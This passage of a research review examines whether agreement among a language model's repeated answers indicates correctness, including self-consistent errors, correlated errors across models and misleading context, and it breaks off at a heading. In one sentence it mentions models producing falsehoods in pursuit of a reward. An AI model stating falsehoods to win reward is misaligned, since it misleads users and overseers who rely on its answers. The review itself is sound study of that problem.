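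An answer with 90% agreement across these models' samples has a chance of being right that is far from 90%, though agreement could still tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

### Semantic entropy as an error detector

The best-known evidence on ranking is Farquhar and colleagues' study of semantic entropy in *Nature*. They tested six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, all now long out of date. The models answered 400 questions from each of five sets, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and arithmetic word problems. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, so it ranked a right answer above a wrong one about four times in five. The score stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes, and other signals did worse on the same questions.

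The researchers also applied the method to longer texts. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online, and the researchers labelled 150 of the claims in them as true or false. For each claim, a model produced questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three times, and the researchers measured how much those answers and the original claim differed in meaning. Claims with high entropy, meaning more disagreement, were again more likely to be false.

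Farquhar and colleagues excluded consistent errors from their claim, including mistakes learned from bad training data (such as common misconceptions), falsehoods that a model produces in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. In the University of Oxford's announcement (2024), Farquhar said, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

The models' answers to the test questions still included errors of these kinds, so the figure of 0.790 probably understates how well the method detects the arbitrary errors it was designed for. The researchers concluded from the method's success that arbitrary errors made up a large part of the models' mistakes. That was reasonable for the models they tested, but it may not hold for later ones.

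The researchers' choice of questions also favoured the method. Some of the question sets come with a passage that contains the answer, but the researchers withheld it because the models made too few errors when they could read it. A model that has to recall an obscure fact unaided is likely to give different answers from one sample to the next.

### Testing the consistency hypothesis

Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, tested three versions of the assumption behind these methods. The most practical is that a right answer resembles the model's other answers to the same question more than a wrong answer does. That resemblance can be measured without an answer key, so it can serve as a confidence score. The other two versions involve resemblances that do require a key to measure. One is that right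 answers resemble other right answers more than wrong answers do, and the other is that right answers resemble one another more than wrong answers resemble one another.

The researchers used three datasets of questions, two of news articles to summarize, and three of requests to turn into SQL, a database query language. The models were again older ones, such as Granite 13B and LLaMA 3 8B. Each model gave 30 answers per item, five at each of six temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5, and the researchers measured the similarity of two answers mainly by the share of words they had in common. All three versions of the hypothesis held on average in all eight datasets.

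An average over thousands of questions can hide variation, so Xiao and colleagues also split each dataset into small groups and tested the hypothesis in each. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, they used groups of five or six questions. Right answers resembled the other answers significantly more than wrong ones did in about 60% of those groups. That figure may be too high, because each answer takes part in 29 comparisons with the others, and a standard significance test wrongly treats those comparisons as independent.

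Average resemblance, used as a confidence score, had an AUROC of 0.82 on questions about a given passage, 0.80 on trivia and 0.74 on database queries. These results are close to the one in *Nature*, although the models, tasks and ways of comparing answers differed.

### What changes agreement but not knowledge

Lowering the temperature raises agreement, which can make it miscalibrated. Suppose that, on some set of questions, a model gives one single-token answer with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4, and the first is right 60% of the time. At temperature 1, agreement is perfectly calibrated. At temperature 0.5, the first answer's share rises to 0.69, but it is still right 60% of the time. Agreement calibrated at one temperature will therefore usually be miscalibrated at another, and levels of agreement from studies with different settings are hard to compare. Temperature also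 affects how well agreement separates right answers from wrong ones. Xiao and colleagues found a larger difference in agreement between right and wrong answers when they sampled at a range of temperatures than when they took every sample at 0.25.

The number of samples also matters, because the most common answer in a small batch often leads partly by luck. If a model gives two answers equally often, the true agreement is 0.50, but the leading answer's share averages 0.62 in batches of ten and 0.56 in batches of 50. Wang and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. They correct for it by picking the most common answer from half of the samples and measuring its share in the other half. With two equally likely answers, this gives 0.50 on average.

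The correction matters most when the top two answers are nearly tied and makes almost no difference when one is far ahead. Across the 15 combinations of model and question set in the table above, it never reduced the calibration error by more than 0.02. For Claude on SimpleQA, the error fell from 0.353 to 0.345. Having too few samples can therefore explain only a small part of the gap between agreement and accuracy.

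More samples improve the ranking of answers, but the gains soon shrink. In *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023) counted how many of PaLM's samples at temperature 0.5 matched its greedy answer. On clear questions, the AUROC was 0.789 with three samples, 0.811 with five and 0.830 with ten.

#### Training after pretraining

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) examined how training a model to follow instructions affects agreement. It tested base models, which are trained only to predict text, and models that had also been trained to follow instructions, often with reinforcement learning. The models had 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and answered four question sets in a single word, in a full sentence, or after writing out their reasoning. Agreement was reliably well calibrated only for base models that answered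 without reasoning first. Calibration was less reliable for base models that reasoned first and for instruction-trained models in all three styles.

Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that base models are well calibrated because training corrects miscalibration that is easy to fix. Suppose a base model gives its most common answer 70% of the time on questions where that answer is right 60% of the time. It could predict its training text better by moving some probability to other answers. Training should find this improvement if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. When the model reasons first, it may not settle on an answer until the end, so it can't adjust the probabilities of its first words accordingly. The researchers proved that a model is well calibrated exactly when no improvement of this kind remains. Their claim that training makes these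 improvements rests on weaker theorems and on their experiments.

Training for correct answers instead rewards a model for always giving the answer it has most evidence for. Suppose its evidence gives one answer a 60% chance of being right and another 40%. If it gives the answers in those proportions, it is right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), but if it always gives the first, it is right 60% of the time. Training therefore pushes agreement towards 100% even when the model has learned nothing new about the question. The effect varies between models, as o1-preview's good calibration on SimpleQA shows, but it means that 95% agreement in a trained assistant can't be interpreted in the same way as 95% agreement in a base model.

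Further training may harm ranking less than calibration. Cole and colleagues found that a version of PaLM trained to follow instructions was more accurate on clear questions than the original (65.8% compared with 51.7%), while the AUROC of agreement was only a little lower (0.797 compared with 0.830). Xiao and colleagues found that the consistency hypothesis held less strongly for a model trained specifically on database queries than for one given only a few examples in its prompt. They suggest that specialized training makes wrong answers less varied, but the two were different models to begin with, so the training may not be the whole explanation.

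#### Questions with more than one meaning

Agreement can also be low because the question is unclear. "Where is the world cup going to be?" might call for a country or for a list of cities. A model that knows both answers, and reads the question each way half the time, will have an agreement of only 0.5. Cole and colleagues separate uncertainty about what a question means from uncertainty about its answer. The probability of an answer a to a question q combines the two:

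P(a | q) = Σ P(a | d) P(d | q)

Here d runs over the possible meanings of the question. Low agreement may come from either factor, and the samples alone don't reveal which.

Ambiguous questions are common and hard to detect. Cole and colleagues cite an earlier study in which annotators judged more than half of the questions in a set of real Google searches to be underspecified. The best detection method they tried was 58% accurate, while labelling every question ambiguous would have scored 53%.

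PaLM stated an interpretation of each question before answering, and an answer counted as correct if it was right under any of the interpretations. On the ambiguous set, agreement then had an AUROC of 0.821, almost the same as on clear questions. But agreement was much less useful there for deciding which questions to answer. A system that had to be right on 80% of the questions it answered could answer 45.4% of the clear questions but only 26.2% of the ambiguous set.

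### How the questions shape the correlation

Psychologists met a similar problem when they studied how well people judge their own answers. In most experiments, people are right more often when they are confident, which seems to show that they can tell when they know something. Koriat argues in *When Reality Is Out of Focus* (2018) that this result depends on the questions researchers choose.

In the psychologist Asher Koriat's model, a person answering a two-choice question calls to mind a sample of considerations, such as facts, associations and impressions. The person chooses the answer that most of these considerations support, and feels more confident the more consistently they support it. Koriat describes this as using reliability as a stand-in for validity. The process closely resembles repeated sampling from a language model, except that the person does the sampling mentally, before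 giving a single answer.

People who live in the same world draw on much the same considerations. The model therefore predicts that people will be more confident in more popular answers, whether or not those answers are right. On most everyday questions, the popular answer is right, so confidence also tracks accuracy. On questions that most people get wrong, confidence should be higher for the wrong answers.

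This is easy to miss. In one of Koriat's early experiments, students looked at pairs of opposites in languages they didn't know, such as "tuun" and "luk", and guessed which word meant "deep" and which meant "shallow". They did better than chance and were more accurate when they felt more confident. In a second experiment, Koriat added pairs that most people would match wrongly. On those pairs, the students were more confident when they were wrong.

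The 2018 paper brings together 16 experiments on general knowledge, the lengths of lines, the areas of shapes, memory for words and sentences, and predictions of what other people would choose. In one set of geography questions, the researchers deliberately included items that mislead people, such as whether Lima lies east or west of Miami. (It lies to the east, but many people picture South America directly below North America.) In all 16 experiments, people were more confident in right answers than in wrong ones on ordinary items, and the reverse was true on misleading items. In two of the memory experiments, people got the misleading items right slightly more than half the time, 56% to 57%, but they were still more confident in their wrong answers.

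Koriat then ran an experiment with 120 students and 124 questions, balanced so that most people got half right and half wrong.

| Questions | Average accuracy | Average confidence | AUROC of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people right | 68.6% | 70.0% | 0.600 |
| Most people wrong | 31.0% | 69.8% | 0.432 |
| All | 49.8% | 69.9% | 0.516 |

The students were as confident about the questions they mostly got wrong as about those they mostly got right. Over the whole set, their confidence was barely better than chance at picking out right answers. In an earlier study that drew its questions at random from comparisons of the populations and areas of European countries, the AUROC for confidence was 0.674.

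A simple calculation shows how the same thing could happen with a language model. Suppose it answers many two-option questions, and its chance of giving the right answer is spread evenly between 30% and 100% across them. With enough samples, agreement equals the chance of giving the more common answer. Agreement is between 50% and 100% when that answer is right, and between 50% and 70% when it is wrong. Three in five right answers therefore have agreement above 70%, higher than any wrong answer. The other two in five have higher agreement than a random wrong answer half the time. This gives an AUROC of 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, close to the figure in *Nature*, though a different range of questions would give a different result.

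| Model's chance of answering correctly, spread evenly over | Questions where the most common answer is right | AUROC of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 40% to 100% | 83% | 0.90 |
| 30% to 100% | 71% | 0.80 |
| 10% to 100% | 56% | 0.60 |
| 0% to 100% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0% to 70% | 29% | 0.20 |

The model's self-knowledge is the same in every row. Agreement has a high AUROC in the first two only because they contain no questions that the model nearly always gets wrong. The same reasoning applies to the consistency hypothesis. If 25 of 30 samples give the same wrong answer, the five right ones agree with fewer of the other samples, so the hypothesis fails on that question. Whether it holds for a whole dataset depends partly on how many such questions the dataset contains.

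This argument is weaker for open questions, which have many possible wrong answers. A model that doesn't know who won an award in 2010 can name a different person in each sample, so its errors may have low agreement even if it gets most questions wrong. SimpleQA provides good evidence of this. When Wei and colleagues asked each question once, GPT-4o was right on 38% and o1-mini on only 8%. Two-option questions that hard would have produced a negative correlation in the table above, yet on SimpleQA accuracy rose with the frequency of the answer for both models. Easy questions therefore can't explain the positive correlation, and many of the wrong answers must have scattered more than the right ones did.

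Even so, the AUROC of agreement on one set of questions is a poor predictor of its AUROC on another, especially if the questions in the second set have few answer options or many of them involve common misconceptions.

### Consistent misreading of an eye chart

In *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026) showed four commercial chatbots eye charts for people who can't read letters. Each chart contains 61 copies of the letter E in shrinking sizes, and the task is to say whether each one points left, right, up or down. There are only three possible wrong answers for each E, so errors can easily match. On four of the charts, every E pointed the same way.

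The researchers counted a reading of one of these charts as consistent if the model gave the same direction for all 61 letters. In its faster mode, Gemini was consistent in 96% of trials but only 43.0% accurate over all the E charts, including two with mixed directions. It read nearly all the right-facing letters correctly, but only 11.0% of the left-facing ones, 1.4% of those pointing down and none of those pointing up. When it was wrong, it usually answered "right".

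Claude's results are even closer to the pattern that Koriat found in people. In its faster mode, Claude was consistent in every trial, but its accuracy was 100% on the chart pointing down, 99.5% on the one pointing left and 0% on the one pointing up, which it usually read as pointing down. Its consistency therefore couldn't be used to tell which chart it had misread.

This kind of consistency differs from agreement across samples because the 61 answers came from one reply about one image, so the model could have repeated a direction it gave early on. Wasif and colleagues also checked repeatability more directly by comparing the main direction that different operators got from the same model, chart and instructions. In its faster mode, Grok was consistent within a chart in 98% of trials, but two operators got the same direction only 50% of the time. With Claude's faster mode, two operators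 got the same direction 100% of the time. Asking again would have revealed that Grok's readings were unstable, but Claude would have given the same wrong answer for the chart pointing up.

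## Wrong answers that a model repeats every time

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) use the term "self-consistent errors" for mistakes like Claude's misreading of the upward-pointing eye chart. They counted these errors in models of different sizes and tested how well several methods detect them.

### Counting self-consistent errors

If a model's greedy answer to a question is wrong, the researchers draw 15 samples at temperature 0.5 and use the two-way entailment check from Kuhn and colleagues to test whether each sample means the same as the greedy answer. The error is self-consistent if all 15 match it and inconsistent otherwise.

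Requiring all 15 samples to match is a strict standard, since a model that gives some wrong answer 95% of the time at this temperature will give it in all 15 samples only 46% of the time. But the low temperature makes the standard easier to meet. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model gives one wrong single-token answer with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2. The first answer would appear in all 15 samples about 4% of the time. At temperature 0.5, its probability rises to 0.94 and the chance of 15 matches to about 40%. Some of the errors that Tan and colleagues count as self-consistent would therefore show some disagreement at temperature 1.

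Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. The tests covered five Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and four Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models with 1 to 70 billion, using science questions (SciQ) and trivia (TriviaQA).

In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, the model made 100 unanimous errors and 210 scattered ones. Suppose a larger model gave unanimous right answers to half of those 210 questions and answered the rest as before. Its errors would fall from 310 to 205, and the unanimous share of them would rise from 32% to 49%. Unanimous answers would be right slightly more often, 88% of the time instead of 86%. Agreement can thus remain good evidence for an answer even as disagreement flags a smaller share of the remaining errors.

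Even if the total stays steady, a larger model may correct some self-consistent errors and start to repeat one wrong answer on questions where a smaller model's wrong answers varied. The nine models date from 2024, but errors with high agreement remained common in at least one later model. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, when its agreement was above 0.8. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, warns against reading that figure too precisely, because students on a graduate course submitted the runs and nobody logged the model versions.

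### How much the detectors lose

To compare detection methods, Tan and colleagues built two test sets for each model and subject, one in which every wrong answer was self-consistent and one in which every wrong answer was inconsistent. Both sets had the same number of wrong answers and the same number of right ones. Probes usually improve with more training examples, so unequal sets could have produced a difference unrelated to the type of error.

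The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B on science questions. The last column gives the range for self-consistent errors across four models and both subjects.

| Signal | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors | Self-consistent errors, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Average token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.53–0.75 |
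| Probe trained on the other subject | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe trained on the same subject | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy does worse than guessing at detecting self-consistent errors, because these errors have entropy close to zero while some right answers vary across samples. This result follows almost entirely from the definition, since the researchers selected errors that showed no disagreement and then tested a measure of disagreement.

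The drops in the other rows are more informative, because those signals don't measure disagreement between samples. P(True) falls from 0.76 to 0.63, so the model is also worse at recognizing these errors when asked to judge them. The probes' scores fall too, which means the network's internal activity separates self-consistent errors from right answers less clearly than it separates inconsistent errors from right answers. Even so, a probe at 0.79 is much more useful than semantic entropy at 0.46.

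The equal numbers in the two sets were the researchers' choice, so these results can't show how often either kind of error occurs or how well a detector would do on a model's ordinary mistakes. If right answers score the same in both cases, the AUROC on a mixture is a weighted average:

AUROC = w × AUROC(self-consistent) + (1 − w) × AUROC(inconsistent)

Here w is the share of errors that are self-consistent. For semantic entropy on Llama-3.1-8B, the result is 0.84 if w is a tenth, 0.74 if it is a third and 0.67 if it is a half. If w rises as models grow, semantic entropy will get worse at finding errors overall, even if its performance on each kind of error stays the same.

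### Rare facts tend to scatter

Tan and colleagues suggest that these repeated errors may come from misconceptions in the training text or biases from later training, but they leave the question open and call for controlled experiments. Lacking a fact is often not enough to make a model repeat the same wrong answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn.

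Birthdays follow no pattern, so if a model hasn't learned someone's birthday, there is little to push it towards any one date. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on errors about such facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model trained only to predict text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. If the model spread its wrong guesses over the calendar, its samples would disagree, which would expose nearly all of these errors. A model repeats an error only if something draws it towards one particular wrong answer.

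### What draws a model to one wrong answer

The training text may contain the error. TruthfulQA, a test that Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published in 2022, measures how often models state falsehoods that many people believe. In their experiments, larger models were generally less truthful, as one would expect if those models had learned the popular answers better. Kalai and colleagues cite the work as evidence that models copy errors from their training data, but also report that later stages of training reduce common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. TruthfulQA doesn't measure how often a model repeats an answer when asked again.

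A model can also lack a skill that the question requires. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 every time, so at least five of its wrong answers matched. Models receive text as tokens, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out and correctly found one D.

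#### Misleading associations

The clearest controlled evidence about training text concerns facts that are only correlated. For *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) invented 20,000 people, each with a birth city, university, employer and other attributes, and trained small models on descriptions of half of them. The researchers set the probability that a person's surname determined an attribute, much as a name ending in "-kov" suggests a Russian birthplace, and otherwise the attribute was random.

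Some methods, including probes and measures based on token probabilities, detected false answers well when surnames carried no information about the attribute, but did much worse when surnames determined it 90% of the time. Only the strength of the association had changed, so it must have caused the difference. A surname rule that is right for most people improves a model's predictions, but the model applies it just as firmly to the exceptions. Models trained to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also did so less often when the association was strong, and models with a billion parameters did no better than models with 100 million.

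Wang, Dong and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-5 and three other large models, using ten answers to each SimpleQA question. They measured how often the names in the question and in the model's most common answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. Agreement rose with this overlap, and they report that it did so even when the answers were wrong. This part of the study shows only a correlation, and names that often appear together may differ from other names in many ways, such as how famous they are.

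A model can strongly favour one multiple-choice option even without seeing the question. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) asked GPT-4o nine questions about short passages without showing it the passages, repeating each question 1,200 times with the three options in random order. On three of the nine, GPT-4o chose the same wrong option more than 99% of the time. Bradley then removed the questions as well and asked it to pick an option. It still strongly favoured certain options, sometimes the same ones as before and sometimes not. Near-perfect agreement over 1,200 samples can therefore come from a preference that has little to do with the question.

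#### Training that rewards a best guess

Developers usually compare models on tests that give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise the score. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine graded this way. They propose telling the model that a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so that answering raises the expected score only if the answer's chance of being right is above t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points.

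Rewarding guesses explains why a model answers when it doesn't know, but not why it makes the same guess every time. The repetition could come from later training, which, as described above, pulls the model towards the answer with the most evidence. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with their instruction-trained versions. They counted confident errors, meaning wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95.

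Base models made confident errors on 0.2% to 0.5% of about 22,000 factual questions, and the instruction-trained versions on 2.5% to 9.3%. When the researchers sampled the instruction-trained models' confident errors ten more times at temperature 0.7, 68.4% came back as the same false answer. The exact size of the increase is uncertain because the paper's tables disagree. For Qwen3-8B, one table lists 50 confident errors before instruction training and 1,768 after, while another lists 92 and 924. In every pair of models, the instruction-trained version made more confident errors than the base version. Without the chat formatting, the trained models made fewer confident errors, but still 4 to 14 times as many as the base models.

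Huang and colleagues also report that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 for base models to 0.51 for instruction-trained ones. The 0.51 probably applies only to confident errors, since they resampled only those. Semantic entropy still detected inconsistent errors well in Tan and colleagues' models, which were also instruction-trained.

Preference training may cause some of these errors. It uses pairs of answers to train a model to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. In a common version called direct preference optimization, widening the gap between the two always improves the training score, however wide the gap already is. Huang and colleagues tested whether this contributes to confident errors by limiting the gap. After eight passes through the training data, Mistral-7B made 2,409 confident errors without the limit and 1,559 with it, a 35% reduction. After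 one pass, the reduction was only 2%. Unlimited widening can therefore produce confident errors, but it seems to matter mainly when training is unusually long.

#### Reasoning before answering

Reasoning models differ from other models in their training data and size as well as in how they answer, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of reasoning. Althoubi avoided this problem with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, which can answer with or without reasoning using the same weights. Each model answered every question eight times in each mode. For each question, Althoubi calculated the chance that two wrong samples, picked at random, give the same answer:

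C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong samples and nₐ is the number that give wrong answer a. If six samples are wrong and five of them give the same answer, C is 20/30, or 0.67.

Reasoning raised the average of C in all ten comparisons (two models on five sets of questions), with a median increase of 0.13. For Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics, the average rose from 0.38 to 0.51. Many of the individual increases are small enough to be chance, so the evidence is that all ten differences are in the same direction. The increase was almost as large on questions that the model got wrong at least twice both with and without reasoning, which suggests that reasoning did not raise C just by fixing the questions where errors scattered.

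Reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right, from 37% to 14% on average. Like a larger model in Tan and colleagues' study, a reasoning model makes fewer mistakes, but a larger share of its mistakes are repeated across samples. With reasoning on, agreement was slightly worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. For Qwen3-8B, agreement's AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.92 on the competition mathematics set and from 0.87 to 0.81 on the other four sets.

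### Asking a second model

If a repeated error comes from something peculiar to one model, another model may not share it. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues used this difference to improve error detection. They give a question and the first model's answer to a second model, train a probe on the second model's internal activity, and combine its score with the score from a probe on the first model. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, this raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87.

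Some of that gain comes from using a more capable model, not just a different one. Qwen2.5-7B's own probe scored 0.825 on the model's self-consistent errors on science questions. Adding a probe on Llama-3.2-3B, a smaller model from another family, raised the score to 0.845. Adding one on Qwen2.5-72B instead, a much larger model from the same family, raised it to 0.869, and the best combination of the two Qwen probes used only the 72B model's.

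Other studies find that different models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models on questions that mostly had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models.

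The 9.6% and the 60% are compatible because Kim and colleagues count only questions that both models got wrong, while Tan and colleagues include those that the second model got right. If a second model is wrong on a fifth of the first one's self-consistent errors and gives the same wrong answer on half of those, the overlap is 10%. A fixed list of options also allows fewer wrong answers than an open question does, so two models are more likely to match.

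#### When every model is wrong

Bradley examined the results of 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a test with over 12,000 questions, and found 160 questions that all of them missed. If the models had guessed at random among the nine wrong options, about 23% of them would have picked the most common wrong answer on a typical question. The actual shares were spread roughly evenly between 23% and 100%. The models therefore agreed on wrong answers more than chance would predict, though they were seldom unanimous.

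On seven of these questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same option, which the answer key marked wrong. In six of the seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Agreement among models was therefore a good way to find mistakes in the answer key. Such mistakes may also explain part of Kim and colleagues' finding about accurate models, because two models that both give the true answer are counted as sharing an error when the key is wrong.

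In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) measured how often a panel of four models from different companies (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) unanimously gave the same wrong answer. No method based on their agreement can catch such an error, so Liu calls this rate the shared-error floor. In Liu's simplest model, the floor is the chance that all four are wrong multiplied by the chance that, when they are, they all give the same wrong answer. If each has an 80% chance of giving that answer, the second factor is 0.8⁴, or 41%.

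| Questions | Shared-error floor | Accuracy of the panel's majority answer |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 0% | 70% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 0.4% | 96% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 3.0% | 37% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 4.0% | 73% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 14.3% | 46% |

Unanimous wrong answers can be rare across a benchmark and still make up a large share of the unanimous answers. On GPQA, the panel was unanimous on only about 26 of the 198 questions, so a few errors were enough to lower its accuracy on those to 77%. On MATH-500, it was unanimous on 85% of the problems and right on 99.5% of those.

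Liu looked at all six unanimous GPQA errors. Two were right answers that the automatic grader rejected because of their format. In a third, all four models gave an energy per mole where the answer key had the same quantity per gram, which is arguably not a factual error. In the other three, the models made the same assumption or omission. For example, all four counted a particle's revolutions in an accelerator the same way and got 2,500, while the key had 3,536. With so few cases, the 3% is best read as an upper limit on real shared errors for this panel and these questions.

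#### How much independence a second model adds

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, worked out how often two models will both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Two models that each accept 20% of false claims would both accept 4% of them if their errors were independent. With a correlation of 0.36 between their errors, they would both accept 9.8%, and with a correlation of 0.26, 8.2%. If the correlation stayed at 0.36 but one model's error rate were halved to 10%, they would both accept 6.3%, so in this example a more accurate second model helps more than one whose errors are less correlated with the first's.

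Gorbett and colleagues found results consistent with this when they used probes to read whether each of 15 open models accepted a claim. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between them from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The probes made fewer errors than the models' written answers, but their errors were at least as correlated.

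Some shared errors can be detected without an answer key. In an example from Gorbett and colleagues, if two models agree that 61 is less than 72 and also that 61 is greater than 72, both have made a mistake. Checking for contradictions fails if both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because their answers are then consistent.

Adding more models has the same limit. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Wavering Oracles*, found an average error correlation of 0.285 among seven models. By a standard approximation, seven votes with that correlation are equivalent to about 7/(1 + 6 × 0.285) = 2.6 independent votes. The most common answer was right on 88.6% of their questions, while the best single model was right on 95.3%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which tested 15 models, the majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions and the best model on 90.5%.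 Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not show which one.

A varied panel can still do much better than repeated sampling. In Liu's tests, errors had an average correlation of 0.68 between samples from one model, 0.52 between models from one family and 0.47 between models from different families. The panel of four solved 70% of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, while a majority vote over 32 samples from Qwen3-235B solved 43%. The panel also did better than repeated samples from models of the same average accuracy, though its advantage almost disappeared on GPQA.

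On AIME 2024, panels of different models found the right answer more often than repeated samples from one model did, but their agreement was a less reliable guide to which majority answers to trust. The AUROC of agreement was 0.10 to 0.13 lower for the panels.

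## What happens when the wording or the context changes

In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 995 questions that the model Qwen3-30B answered correctly in all 30 samples at temperature 0.7. They then asked each question again, this time with invented replies attributed to other AI systems, all giving the same plausible wrong answer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. For example, the model had consistently named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but it changed its answer when the invented replies gave Jacob Palis.

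The model knew all 995 answers, judged by repeated sampling. Experiments can test whether it still gives such answers when the prompt changes but the fact stays the same. A changed answer is harder to interpret, though, because the change may be justified.

### Testing the surrounding facts

Xu and colleagues suspected that a model holds on to an answer better if it also knows related facts. They assembled 2,000 questions with an average of about eight related questions each. Some ask whether the right answer has a certain property, some ask about a consequence of it, and some ask the model to pick it out from similar candidates. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the related questions, and each one needed the approval of at least two of three human experts. The researchers combine the results into a score for neighbour consistency:

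S = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

Here p is the share of samples that answer the main question correctly, and p₁ to pₘ are the same shares for the m related questions. Suppose a model always answers the main question correctly and gets four related questions right in 100%, 100%, 50% and 20% of samples. The score is 0.1^(1/4), or 0.56, while an ordinary average of the four shares would be 0.68. Low shares reduce the score more than they would reduce an average, and the score is zero if the model always gets any one of the related questions wrong.

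For each model, the researchers took the questions it had answered correctly in every sample and compared the 35% with the highest scores to the 35% with the lowest. They added one misleading reply from another participant to the prompt. The table shows how far accuracy fell, as a share of its starting value.

| Model | High-scoring questions | Low-scoring questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16.0% | 25.7% |
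| Qwen3-30B | 17.6% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 11.3% | 22.6% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 18.7% | 28.3% |

Agreement was perfect in both groups, so it could not have predicted the difference. The score did predict it, although popularity may explain part of this. DeepSeek-V3 rated the questions' popularity from 1 to 10, and the median was about 7 for high-scoring questions and about 4 for low-scoring ones. The answer to a popular question probably appears many times in a model's training data, which could make the model less likely to change that answer whether or not it knows the related facts. The accuracy figures also leave out replies that gave no answer, and the reasoning model declined to answer more often on low-scoring questions.

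How far accuracy falls also depends on the set-up. In the main experiment, when every other participant gave the wrong answer, Qwen3 was still right about 81% of the time on high-scoring questions and 62% on low-scoring ones, far above the 33.8% in the first test. Accuracy was much higher when one participant gave the right answer.

The score can't replace agreement where nobody knows the truth, because calculating it requires the right answers to the main question and to all the related ones. But some of the weaknesses behind a low score are visible without an answer key. When the researchers asked in which city in Waldo County, Maine, a certain railroad began, one model answered Belfast in every sample. When they asked separately whether Belfast is in Waldo County, it answered no, so at least one of those answers must be wrong.

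Developers can also train a model to resist misleading context. Xu and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-32B 100 facts that it had got wrong. Training on paraphrased questions and answers raised its accuracy to 92.4%, but only to 30.9% under misleading context. When they also trained it to give the same answer regardless of the preceding text, it scored 93.0% on the plain questions and 60.6% under misleading context. The same training could make a model equally likely to keep a false answer, so keeping an answer under misleading context is not evidence that the answer is true.

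### When changing the answer is reasonable

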